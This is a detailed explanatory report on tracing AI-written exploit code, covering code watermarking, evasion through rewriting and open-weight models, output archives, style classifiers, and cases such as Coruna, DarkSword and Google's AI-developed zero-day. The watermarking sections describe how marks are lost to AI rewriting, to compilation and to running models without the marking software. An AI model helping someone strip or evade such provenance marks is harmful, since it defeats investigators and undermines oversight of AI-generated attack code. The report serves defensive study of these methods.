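If attackers already know about a flaw, a long embargo greatly increases exposure. In the example, a deadline that brings the patch forward by 60 days prevents 60 million device-days of exposure, which is more than all the exposure after patch day.

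A deadline doesn't help if the maintainer can't meet it. On 3 November, Google Project Zero listed 57 fixed flaws from its 2026 reports. Maintainers had fixed only 19 of them within 30 days, and 28 took more than 45, with a median of 42 days. Most of these fixes came from large companies such as Apple, Samsung and Adobe, which have paid security staff. Six more flaws were past the 90-day deadline with no fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

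Some of the slower companies may have timed their fixes to the deadline. Most of Samsung's fixes took between 64 and 94 days, and a shorter deadline might have sped some of them up. Small projects aren't always slower. FreeType, an open-source program for drawing fonts, fixed each of the four flaws reported to it within four days. But four is a small number, and a volunteer who can handle one report overnight may not be able to handle fifty that quickly.

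When a maintainer misses the deadline, publication exposes a flaw to attackers before users can patch it. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic's cut to 30 days removes two thirds of the time for handling a serious flaw. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and will agree on separate schedules for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, since neither can always be fixed in 30 days. It also exempts AI findings that no human has reviewed, but has not said what deadline applies to them.

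A 30-day deadline is easier to defend for flaws that other models would probably find soon and that come with a good suggested patch. The risk of publishing too early is greater for a complicated flaw in a project with a long queue. Anthropic's policy lets it treat these cases differently through extensions, but extensions also make the deadline less predictable for everyone else.

Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted ten flaws that were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November the company still had overdue reports of high and critical severity, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The first extensions run out in mid-December 2026. If a flaw is still unpatched by then, Anthropic will have to either publish the details or let another deadline pass.

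## Watermarks in generated code

If the tester's malicious photo turns up in an attack on a clinic a year from now, Anthropic's 30-day logs of her request will probably have been deleted. A watermark could outlast the logs because the evidence would be in the code itself.

The usual kind is a statistical pattern in the tokens a model chooses, which a developer can test for with a secret key.

### Adding and detecting a mark

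A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and turns the scores into probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to bias which tokens the model picks, and many later methods build on it. Software around the model uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The model then tends to pick a green token when several tokens would do about equally well, but it still picks a red one when that is the only token that makes sense.

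The detector doesn't need the model. With the key, it can work out which tokens were green at each position, count them and calculate

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *T* is the number of tokens checked, *G* is the number of green tokens among them, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. Someone writing without the key picks green tokens only by chance, so unmarked text should contain about *γT* of them. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the green count usually varies from *γT* by chance. So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds *γT*.

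In 200 tokens of ordinary prose with *γ* = 0.5, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 150, *z* is about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted text as marked when *z* was above 4, which should happen to unmarked text about three times in 100,000. In their own test on 200-token news passages, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages, which averaged 159.5 green tokens.

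### Why code is harder to mark

A model has fewer choices when it writes code than when it writes prose. For example, once a loop that adds up a list of numbers has been started, the rest is nearly fixed, so a person and a model would write much the same thing.

Suppose only 60 tokens in a 200-token program could have varied, and the model chose green for 45 of them. The programming language largely determined the other 140, and about half of those, 70, are green by chance. That makes 115 green tokens in total, and *z* is only about 2.1. The model favoured green as strongly as in the prose example, but the fixed tokens lower *z*. If the detector counts only the 60 tokens that could have varied, 45 are green where chance would give 30, and *z* is about 3.9.

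| What the detector counts | *T* | *G* | *z* | Approximate chance of such a score without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the prose | 200 | 150 | 7.1 | 1 in a trillion |
| All tokens in the code | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| Only the tokens in the code that could vary | 60 | 45 | 3.9 | 1 in 19,000 |

Even a score of 3.9 misses the cut-off of 4, though one more green token would have passed it. A longer program also helps. If 30% of the tokens can vary and three quarters of those are green, a detector that counts every token needs about 710 tokens of code to reach 4, while one that skips the fixed tokens needs about 210.

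*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called SWEET. At each step, SWEET calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. It adds the green bonus only when the entropy is above a threshold, and the detector counts only tokens above it. The drawback is that the detector has to run a language model over the code to estimate the entropy, although a smaller model than the original also worked.

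The table gives results for StarCoder, an open-weight coding model, on three sets of Python problems. The researchers chose settings that reduced the share of problems the model solved by at most about a tenth. Detection rates are measured at a false-alarm rate below 5% on human-written code.

| Problem set | Solved without a mark | Original method: solved / detected | SWEET: solved / detected |
|---|---|---|---|
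| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% / 40.2% | 32.6% / 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% / 17.8% | 33.8% / 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% / 15.2% | 23.7% / 38.4% |

SWEET at least doubled the detection rate on every set, but it still missed many programs, partly because they were short. The human-written solutions to these problems average 57 tokens. A full exploit chain would give a detector many more tokens to count.

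### Code that stops working

A stronger green bonus makes the mark easier to find but also makes the model choose worse tokens, and one wrong token can break a program. Researchers often summarise a detector by the chance that it scores a random marked program above a random unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the original mark until this chance passed 90%, StarCoder solved 8.6% of the DS-1000 problems, compared with 18.8% with SWEET and 26.3% without a mark.

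Newer methods have reduced the damage but not removed it. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose where to put the mark. The marked model solved 62.65% of HumanEval problems, compared with 58.05% to 61.65% for earlier marks, and the ranking score for detection was 77.7%. Tools that detect AI-written code without a mark scored between 47.6% and 52.0% on the same problems, so even an imperfect mark was much better than judging by style.

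In November, *TIDEmark* (2026) reported a similar trade-off for diffusion language models, which can generate text out of order. With one watermark, a model solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems, but the detector found only 23.8% of the marked programs. A different watermark raised detection to 81.1% but reduced the share of problems solved to 22.0%. *RMCW* (2026) tested four methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found ranking scores as high as 90.7%, but the marked model again produced fewer working programs than the unmarked one.

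A detector can also have a good ranking score and still be weak. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) retested STONE, which leaves the tokens needed for syntax unmarked. STONE's ranking score was 86.9%, but when false alarms were limited to 1% of unmarked programs, it found only 42.8% of the marked ones, before anyone had edited them. A developer that wants to accuse a customer of leaking an exploit would need a false alarm rate far below 1%.

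The loss of working code may matter less for a model that writes exploits over many steps. These tests mostly count a model's first attempt, whereas a model such as Mythos Preview can run its code and try again if it fails. The watermark would then make a working exploit slower and more expensive to produce rather than prevent it. But the tests use exercises for beginning programmers, which are a poor guide to exploits. An exploit often needs a value to be exactly right, and the model may have even fewer free choices when writing one.

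### Marks that name a user

A plain green-token mark shows only that the code probably came from a system with a particular key. To trace a leak, the developer also needs to know whose account produced the code. It could give each user a separate key and test a leaked file against all of them, but running so many tests makes false matches more likely. With 10,000 users and a cut-off of 4, an unmarked file would match at least one key about 27% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 6 reduces this to about 1 in 100,000, but the file then needs about 144 tokens that could vary instead of 64, if three quarters of them are green.

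The developer could instead write a user number into the code. *MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the vocabulary into tokens that stand for 0 and tokens that stand for 1, so that the model's choices spell out a 24-bit mark. The method avoids comments and variable names, which people can easily change. The researchers tested it on 406 requests for malicious code, based partly on real cases in which criminals had used AI.

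With three open-weight models, a complete mark fitted into about 85% of the programs, which were limited to 400 tokens. On the model where this worked best, 361 programs had a complete mark, and the detector read 353 of them correctly. Ten experienced developers comparing marked and unmarked versions identified the marked one 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers measured how closely the marked programs resembled the unmarked ones but did not report whether the marked programs still ran, so the effect on a working exploit is unclear.

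The bigger concern is attributing code to the wrong person. Half of the 24 bits appear to be for error correction, which would leave only 4,096 possible user numbers. If a program has room for only one copy of the mark, the detector accepts the number it reads without a second copy to check it against. It could therefore read a number in unmarked code, and that number might belong to a real customer. A developer could reduce this risk by using a longer mark and leaving most of the possible numbers unassigned.

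### Marks in the structure of a program

Software can also add a mark after the model has finished writing. A programmer can often write the same thing in two ways, such as "a < b" and "b > a", or name a variable either num_val or NumVal. Choi and colleagues used such choices to store a 24-bit identifier for the model, though the bits could store an account number instead. A secret key determines which bit each choice represents. Several choices count as votes for the same bit, so the identifier can still be readable after a few changes to the program.

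The test covered 1,750 Python files, 500 of them written by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. The detector read every mark correctly and found none in unmarked code. All the marked files were still valid Python, but a valid program can give the wrong answer. One of the method's changes turns "a + b" into "b + a", which is harmless for numbers but gives a different result if the program joins two pieces of text.

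*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked this more directly by running the programs. More than 99.7% of those that worked before marking still passed their tests afterwards. SWEET did worse, especially on harder problems, because it interferes with the model as it writes. But the main version of RoCoMark stores only four bits, which is enough to distinguish 16 models or companies but not thousands of testers.

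### Editing and compilation

The first study of how well marks survive in AI-written Python, *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), found that realistic changes to a program could easily stop a detector from working. Newer marks survive light editing better. Ning and colleagues' mark survived 1,147 of 1,200 edits to marked programs. Choi and colleagues marked GPT-4.1 files, and the identifier survived 98.4% of the time after two changes to variable names and 58.8% after eight. Marks in long files survived more often because those files had more votes for each bit, and in the longest group 99.6% survived eight name changes.

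Few marks survived when another AI model rewrote the whole program. Choi and colleagues could read the identifier in 0% to 1.6% of files rewritten by four newer models, and in 32.8% of files rewritten by the older GPT-3.5. They argue that no mark of this kind can survive a rewrite based only on what the program does, because such a rewrite would come out the same whether or not the original had a mark.

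However, real rewrites often keep some of the original structure, and Zhang and colleagues trained their system on AI-rewritten code to take advantage of this. Its average ranking score across five rewriting models was 74.2%. With one of these models, the detector found 46.4% of marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. At those rates, if ten files in a collection of 1,000 had marks, the detector would find about five and wrongly flag about 46 others. An investigator could therefore use a flag as a lead but not as proof.

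Compilation, which turns source code into processor instructions, discards comments and usually many of the names. *PromptMark* (2026) adds its watermark by giving a model extra instructions, so it also works on models whose internals are closed. But its detector reads the first letters of names and comments, so a compiled program would lose much of the watermark.

There is little direct evidence on compiled exploits. In *DuCodeMark*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two older watermarks meant to show whether someone had trained a model on protected code. They trained models to reconstruct C programs from their compiled form, and statistical tests could not find either mark in the results. A new mark survived, partly because it used text that the compiled program still has to store. All three marks protect training data rather than a model's output, so the results show only what kinds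 of detail compilation tends to keep or destroy.

Larch's malicious photo may not contain a watermark, because a model asked for such a photo would probably write a short program that makes it. The watermark would then be in the program, and a thief needs only the photo.

The DarkSword iPhone kit is a more favourable case for watermarking, because its users left several of the files unchanged. If those files had contained a watermark, it would probably have reached investigators intact. People who take someone else's exploit because they can't write one may have little interest in rewriting it, as long as it works.

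### Cobalt Strike's customer number

The closest real-world test of marked attack code is Cobalt Strike, a non-AI commercial tool that security testers use to imitate attackers and that criminals also use. Since version 3.9, it has put a four-byte customer number into its payloads, the programs it makes to run on a target's computers, according to Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files*. The number comes from the customer's licence and is 0 for free trials. In principle, an investigator who finds a payload could ask Cobalt Strike's maker whose licence produced it.

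In practice, pirated copies often could not be traced to a customer this way. *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) described data on 128,340 payloads that the security company NCC Group had collected from more than 24,000 servers since 2018. Each official installation should have its own number, but the people who cracked the software usually replaced it with a fixed one, so everyone with the same pirated copy had the same number.

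The number still helped incident responders judge quickly, without the maker's help, who was using a payload. If the number was known from pirated copies, the user was probably a criminal rather than a legitimate tester, and NCC Group's own investigations supported this.

Investigators have also used the numbers to connect attacks. In 2026, Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* linked one ransomware affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's software, to four gangs over three years. The company used two customer numbers and its own method of finding Cobalt Strike servers. It had spotted the server used in the latest case about two and a half months before another firm reported on the attack. The public could not identify the affiliate from either number.

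Such links are weaker when many people share a number. Gen Digital's *Decoding Cobalt Strike* warns that many customer numbers come from cracked or leaked versions. Two attacks with the same common number may therefore be unrelated. A rare number is better evidence, and *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* used one to group servers that might belong together.

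It is hard to tell how much the number deterred anyone. Hu reports that the Conti ransomware gang spent $60,000 to get a valid copy, but the maker also vets its buyers, which probably explains most of that price. Pirated copies remained common enough that the maker later took legal action against them.

A statistical watermark in AI-written code would be harder to overwrite than Cobalt Strike's number, which sits in a known place where anyone can read it. It would also be harder for investigators to use, because only someone with the secret key can check for it. A hospital dealing with an attack would have to send the code to the AI developer and wait for an answer, and it might not know which developer to ask.

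Opening the detector to everyone would remove the wait, but it would also let attackers check whether their copy still had the watermark. Choi and colleagues therefore want developers to keep control of detection, limit how often each file can be checked, and record who requests the checks. Investigators would then have to trust the developer's answer, even when the developer's own model might have written the exploit.

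### Tracing, deterrence and attacks

A mark is most likely to deter people the developer has already identified. Larch's tester works for a firm that passed Anthropic's checks and could lose its access. If she knows that her exploits can be traced to her account, she has good reason not to sell them, and even more reason to lock her project folder. Someone who opened an account with a stolen identity has much less to fear from being traced.

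The mark identifies the account that generated the code, but someone else may have leaked it. If a departing employee takes the photo and the program that made it, the evidence still points to the tester. Her firm could find the thief more easily if it put a different mark in each employee's copy. Such marks might have helped Trenchant identify Peter Williams sooner.

A watermark does not stop an exploit from running. Ning and colleagues say their watermark can neither prevent a model from writing malicious code nor make the code harmless. Security software also could not safely block all watermarked code, because the method marks all of a model's code, most of which is harmless.

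### Do developers have to mark code?

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues wrote that no watermark in use could reliably show which model had produced a piece of code. Google announced in 2024 that it would mark text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID, but marking a chatbot's prose does not necessarily mean marking code from a programming tool. The studies above used research systems and public test problems rather than a developer's live product. A company could also mark the code its model generates without saying so, since secrecy makes a mark harder to attack. A secret mark would help investigators but would do little to deter customers, who would not know about it.

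The law on labelling AI content is poorly suited to exploits. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The article does not mention source code, so it covers code only if regulators and courts count code as text. Even then, a mark that only identifies the code as AI-generated would satisfy the rule's main purpose without identifying a user.

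China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, use a broader definition that covers text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information, which could include code. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata with details such as the provider's name and a reference number for the content. The label could help an investigator, but source code is normally plain text with no metadata to hold it, and copying the text into a new file leaves any metadata behind. The measures encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them.

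### Open-weight models

Ordinary green-token marks depend on software that runs alongside the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that software. Ning and colleagues tested open-weight models because they needed access to the models' vocabularies. A criminal with the same access can run the model without a mark. A developer could try to train the model to produce the pattern without that software, but anyone who has the model might be able to remove the pattern with further training.

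The EU's marking duty extends to providers of open-source systems, but complying providers still cannot control what people do with downloaded copies. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag holds, attackers will have an unmarked alternative to each new restricted model within about seven months. After that, an investigator will learn very little from the absence of a mark, since the exploit could have come from an open-weight model, a human programmer or a restricted model whose mark did not survive.

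## Tracing an exploit to its source

Suppose a departing employee of the tester's firm takes her malicious photo from the project folder, and a year from now a criminal gang uses it to attack a clinic. The clinic's investigators would want to know whether AI wrote the exploit (yes), which model wrote it (Claude Mythos 5.2), whose account requested it (the tester's), and who is using it now (the gang). Like a watermark, the account alone would point to the tester, not to the employee who stole the photo or the gang.

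| Question | Evidence that can help | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write it? | Style of the code and comments | Which model wrote it |
| Which model wrote it? | Habits particular to one model; a watermark | Who asked for it |
| Which account requested it? | The developer's stored outputs; login and payment records | Whether the account's owner leaked it |
| Who is using it? | Servers, web addresses, choice of victims | Who wrote it, and how the attacker got it |

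### Searching the developer's records

The most direct method is to search everything the model has written for the exploit. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this for ordinary prose in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The developer stores each output. When someone submits a suspicious passage, software finds the stored output closest in meaning and reports a match if the two are similar enough. Because the software compares meaning, it can recognise reworded passages. With 15 million stored outputs, it caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

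A good match would identify both the model and the account, since the developer knows which account made each request. Code is harder to match than prose, though. Two testers who ask for the same simple function may get almost identical answers, so a match on a short, common piece of code is weak evidence. A model that works on an exploit for hours may also edit a few lines at a time, so the finished file may never appear in a single output. In Larch's case, the outputs would include the program that makes the photo, but not the photo itself.

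The developer must also have kept the output long enough. Anthropic keeps output from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. Google first captured part of Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit, more than a year after Apple released the newest software the kit attacks. If a model had written the kit, the model's developer might have needed records more than a year old to find a match.

Keeping every output for years would create a serious privacy risk. The archive would include companies' unpublished code and security firms' reports on their clients' weaknesses. For a restricted model, it would also include working exploits, some for flaws without a patch, so a thief who broke in could take far more than Peter Williams took from Trenchant.

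A developer could reduce the risk by storing only a hash of each output. A hash would match only exact copies, but that would sometimes be enough, since DarkSword's users left several of its files unchanged. Fingerprints designed to survive small edits would match more copies but reveal more about the customer's code. Alternatively, the developer could keep long-term records only for accounts with permission to develop exploits. Those customers are relatively few and already accept monitoring, but the records would not cover an ordinary user who got an exploit despite the model's refusals.

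No such archive covers a model that someone runs on their own computer, so an investigator can conclude little from a missing match, just as with a missing watermark. Police might find the outputs on a seized computer, but they would already have a suspect by then.

### Recognising a model's style

Without records, an investigator has to work from the code itself. One tool for this is a style classifier, which learns from labelled examples how different authors write code, then predicts who wrote a new sample. It can use names, comments and layout, or deeper habits such as how a program passes data from one step to the next.

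Classifiers have done well at identifying which known model wrote a piece of code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) tested this on C programs. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) used 2,500 web server programs from each of 20 models, training a classifier on part of the collection and testing it on the rest. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test, with two million samples in nine programming languages, written by people and 77 models. Classifiers had to name the model family, such as Llama or Gemini, or say that a person had written the code.

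| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | C, two OpenAI models | 97.6% correct |
| Bisztray and colleagues | C, five models | 95.4% correct |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript, five OpenAI models | 95.8% correct |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript, 10 models | 93.6% to 94.6% correct |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript, 20 models | 86.0% to 88.5% correct |
| Orel and colleagues | Nine languages, 11 model families or human, best classifier | Score of 32.8% |
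| Orel and colleagues | The same, average classifier, models absent from training | Score of 4.6% |

The figures are ranges because Tihanyi and colleagues report higher numbers in their summary than in their detailed results. They also mention a faster training setting that lowered scores by one to three percentage points, which may explain the difference. Orel and colleagues use macro-F1, which combines the share of each family's code that the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that family. The score then averages the families equally. Random guessing scored 5.7%, so the average classifier learned nothing useful about models it had not seen.

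The JavaScript test was easier partly because every sample came from a model the classifier had been trained to recognize, and all the programs did similar work. But the classifier relied on more than tidy comments. After software shortened the names in the programs, it still picked the right one of 20 models 83.6% of the time. When Tihanyi and colleagues tried one of their five-model classifiers on 500 programs for new tasks, its accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points.

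The best classifier in the harder test recognised 99.6% of the human-written code and 81% of the code from OpenAI's models, but only 7% of DeepSeek's. It labelled almost half of StarCoder's code as human. Orel and colleagues were testing their benchmark rather than trying to build the best possible classifier, so a more accurate one is probably possible. Even at the simpler task of telling AI-written code from human-written code, all the classifiers they trained did worse than random guessing when the type of code or the language changed.

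These studies used ordinary programs, and exploits are an unusual type of code. An investigator also rarely has a complete list of suspects. The JavaScript classifier has to choose one of its 20 models, so it would attribute an exploit to one of them even if a person had written it. Tihanyi and colleagues did not test whether someone could frame a model by imitating its style.

### Why most flags can be wrong

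When the code it looks for is rare, a style classifier has the same weakness as a watermark detector, and most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose a security company has one million samples of attack code, and a particular model wrote 1,000 of them, or one in 1,000. The classifier catches 95% of that model's code, which is 950 samples. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The share of flagged samples that the model really wrote is

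950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

About 9% of the flags are correct, so if the company accused the model's developer after every flag, it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

The same classifier does much better when the model's code is more common among the samples.

| Share of samples the model wrote | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
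| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Investigators should therefore use other evidence to narrow the possibilities before relying on style. If they already know the photo came from the tester's firm, and Claude writes half the firm's exploits, a flag for Claude is very likely right.

Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the flagged samples would raise the share of correct flags to about 90%, but only if the two classifiers' errors were independent. Two classifiers that both rely on style may well make the same error on code with neat comments. A match in a developer's records would be better confirmation because it doesn't depend on style.

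Nobody knows what share of attack code a given model writes, and that share probably changes with every new release. A court therefore can't use a claim such as "95% accurate" to work out how likely a particular accusation is to be right.

### Google's AI-developed zero-day

In May 2026, Google's analysts reported a zero-day exploit that they believed criminals had developed with AI. They relied heavily on the code's style to reach that view. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit as a Python script that worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Someone who already had a user's password could use the script to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check at login. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have stopped a planned mass attack before it began.

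The script had many explanatory comments like those in teaching material, detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and a severity score that the analysts thought a model had made up. The type of flaw was also consistent with AI use. A programmer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Traditional testing tools mostly look for crashes and other common errors, whereas strong language models are good at finding contradictions in a program's logic.

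Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini, and it named no other, so the public does not know which model or account the criminals used.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the script, and the comments would look much the same. People find logic errors too, so the type of flaw adds only modest support. "High confidence" is the judgement of experienced analysts rather than a measured error rate. Analysts probably miss many AI-written exploits with less obvious signs, so the number of reported cases is a poor guide to how many exist.

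### Accounts, servers and shared code

A developer can sometimes see attackers using its model before any exploit appears. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert while looking for flaws in router software. These observations link a group to a model, but they do not show that an exploit used in a later attack came from the group's prompts.

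Account records are also less useful when attackers get access indirectly. Google found attackers using intermediaries, automated sign-ups and free trials to get anonymous access to the best models. A payment record might then lead only to a reseller, or might not exist. Anthropic's records on the customers it vets should be more reliable, although the contractor incident in April showed that someone else can use an approved organisation's access.

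Investigators can directly identify which model some malicious programs use. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Investigators can read the model's name in these requests. A saved exploit usually doesn't name the model that wrote it.

Servers can show who is running an attack, but they are weak evidence of who wrote the code. In CyberScoop's *Second iOS exploit kit now in use by suspected Russian hackers*, iVerify's Rocky Cole said that DarkSword ran on the same control servers as Coruna, but that entirely separate people had made the two kits.

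A single kit can contain work by both people and AI. Lookout, another phone security company, found that someone had used a language model to customise both kits. DarkSword's server software had the detailed notes typical of AI-written code and carried the label "Dark sword file receiver". Justin Albrecht of Lookout thought this was too careless for an experienced Russian group. But AI-written server software does not mean AI wrote the exploits.

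### Who wrote Coruna?

Investigators still disagree about how much the evidence on Coruna shows, although it is unusually good. They have the complete kit, including a version with its internal names and comments intact, and several companies have studied it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group did not name a developer, but it found that two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that campaign in 2023 on its own employees' phones.

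iVerify went further. It saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, and said it had "some evidence" that the kit was a leaked US government framework. Cole told CyberScoop that the code was elegantly written and that its comments reminded him of the inside jokes of American defence programmers. Cole has worked around that industry for years, so his impression is worth something. But skilled English-speaking programmers work in other countries too, and one expert's sense of humour is hard for anyone else to check.

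Kaspersky changed its view after examining the kit itself. At first, its researcher Boris Larin told The Hacker News (2026) that Kaspersky had no evidence that anyone had reused the Triangulation code. He said working exploits for both shared flaws were already public, so a skilled team could have written its own versions without seeing that code. Some of the links in Google's report still worked, so Kaspersky's researchers downloaded and decrypted the kit. On 26 March, Kaspersky (2026) announced that it was confident the same author had written the kernel exploits in the kit and in Triangulation.

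Coruna contains five kernel exploits. Kaspersky's technical analysis found that all five shared code and that one was an updated version of the exploit from Triangulation. The updated exploit checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023. Those checks were no use to it, because a test version of iOS 16.5 had already fixed the flaws it relied on. Kaspersky's explanation is that the developers built all five exploits from the same source code and added the checks for the newer ones.

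This is much stronger evidence than a shared flaw. It suggests that someone with the original source code kept developing it, rather than that a later group copied a captured exploit. The team could still have changed, because a buyer or thief with the source code could have continued the work. Kaspersky was also a victim of Triangulation and may have an interest in the result, although the attack gave it the code it needed for the comparison.

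Even if the same people wrote both sets of exploits, no one has proved who they are. Russia blamed US intelligence for Triangulation in 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that the allegation could not be confirmed. The NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky's reports on Coruna name no company or government as the maker.

The most specific claim is that L3Harris's Trenchant unit probably designed Coruna. According to The Hacker News, the news site TechCrunch reported this, citing two former L3Harris employees. Security researcher Costin Raiu noted that several of Coruna's exploits have bird names, such as "cassowary" and "terrorbird", and that Trenchant also used bird names internally. The former employees' account is better evidence, because many other programmers could have chosen bird names.

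TechCrunch also suggested that Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's stolen code, might have acquired Coruna and sold it on. The dates make this possible, since Williams was selling code from 2022 to 2025 and a suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. But prosecutors have not publicly identified Coruna as one of the tools he sold, and he admitted taking at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, while Coruna contains 23. The theory would also have to account for how Coruna's first known user, a customer of a surveillance vendor, got it.

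The link between Coruna's code and Triangulation is therefore well supported, and an American origin is plausible. The evidence for Trenchant's involvement comes mainly from two former employees, and the idea that Williams supplied the kit is still speculation. Investigators have learned more about who used Coruna than about who wrote it, because each attacker needed websites and servers that others could observe.

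### Does the threat of being traced deter anyone?

Like watermarks, other methods of tracing should deter vetted customers most, because the developer knows who they are and can withdraw their access. But these methods deter customers only if they believe someone will trace the code. Trenchant knew who worked for it, and Williams still sold its code for about three years. A long prison sentence is less likely to deter someone who does not expect investigators to identify them.

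False accusations also weaken deterrence. If AI developers suspended customers because of a classifier whose flags were wrong ten times out of eleven, honest testers would have reason to avoid the programme, and guilty testers could plausibly claim they had been flagged by mistake.

Anonymous users have much less to lose from being traced. If an attacker reached the model through a free trial or a reseller, a developer that traces the exploit can close the account, but the attacker may quickly get another. Closing accounts still slows attackers down. To deter them, though, police would have to link the account to a person in a country willing to arrest or extradite that person.

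Governments are even harder to deter, because their hackers usually face no prosecution at home. Public blame for WannaCry and NotPetya did not stop North Korean and suspected Russian groups from developing or using exploits in 2025 and 2026. The blame may still have prevented some attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that a government decided against.

A government can lose some of its tools through exposure. After Kaspersky reported the Triangulation flaws, Apple patched them, and those exploits stopped working on updated phones. But nobody had proved who the developers were, and by Kaspersky's account they went on to write two of Coruna's other kernel exploits after the campaign became public.

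## Containing copies after a leak

Suppose the employee who took the tester's malicious photo posts it on GitHub. By the next morning strangers have downloaded it, and nobody can make them delete their copies. GitHub can still take the page down before more people find it. Security companies can update their products to detect the photo, and Larch can call the clinics that never installed the April fix. If criminals start using the photo, police and hosting companies can try to shut down their servers.

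Taking down a page that hosts leaked exploit code does not remove the copies people have already saved. A patch for the vulnerability protects an organization against every copy of the exploit, but only once the organization installs it.

### Removing public copies

A version of DarkSword, the iPhone exploit kit, appeared on GitHub in March 2026. The news site TechCrunch asked Microsoft, which owns GitHub, about it, but Microsoft did not immediately respond, according to 9to5Mac's *DarkSword exploit, which affects outdated versions of iOS, leaks on GitHub*. Public reporting does not establish whether or when GitHub removed the files.

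GitHub would have had to act very quickly to make much difference. Matthias Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of iVerify, told TechCrunch that he didn't think anyone could contain the DarkSword kit any more, because someone with no knowledge of iPhones could have it running within hours. The Russian state group Star Blizzard was using DarkSword three days after the reported leak.

GitHub's rules may not have called for removal anyway. GitHub bans using its site to carry out attacks, but it supports posting exploits for research. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict an exploit that attackers are delivering from GitHub itself. It usually puts the files behind a login and removes them only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub does not intend them to purge every copy from the site. DarkSword's known users ran the kit from their own servers,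 so restricting the GitHub copy could have made the kit harder for others to find but would not have interrupted those attacks.

These rules came out of a dispute in March 2021. Attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through a set of flaws called ProxyLogon. Microsoft had already issued patches when a researcher posted a proof of concept on GitHub. GitHub took it down, explaining that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw, but copies stayed up on archive sites. Microsoft makes Exchange and owns GitHub, so some researchers suspected it of protecting its own product. GitHub asked for comments in April and published the new rules in June, keeping the right to remove exploits to disrupt active attacks, according to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021).

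The same conflict of interest came up again in May 2026. An anonymous researcher, Nightmare-Eclipse, had been posting zero-day exploits for Windows during a public feud with Microsoft. GitHub banned the account without saying why, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. The researcher then put six tools on GitHub's rival GitLab, which suspended that account on 26 May, about three days after GitHub's ban. Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026) dates the campaign's start to 2 April, so some of the tools had probably been public for weeks.

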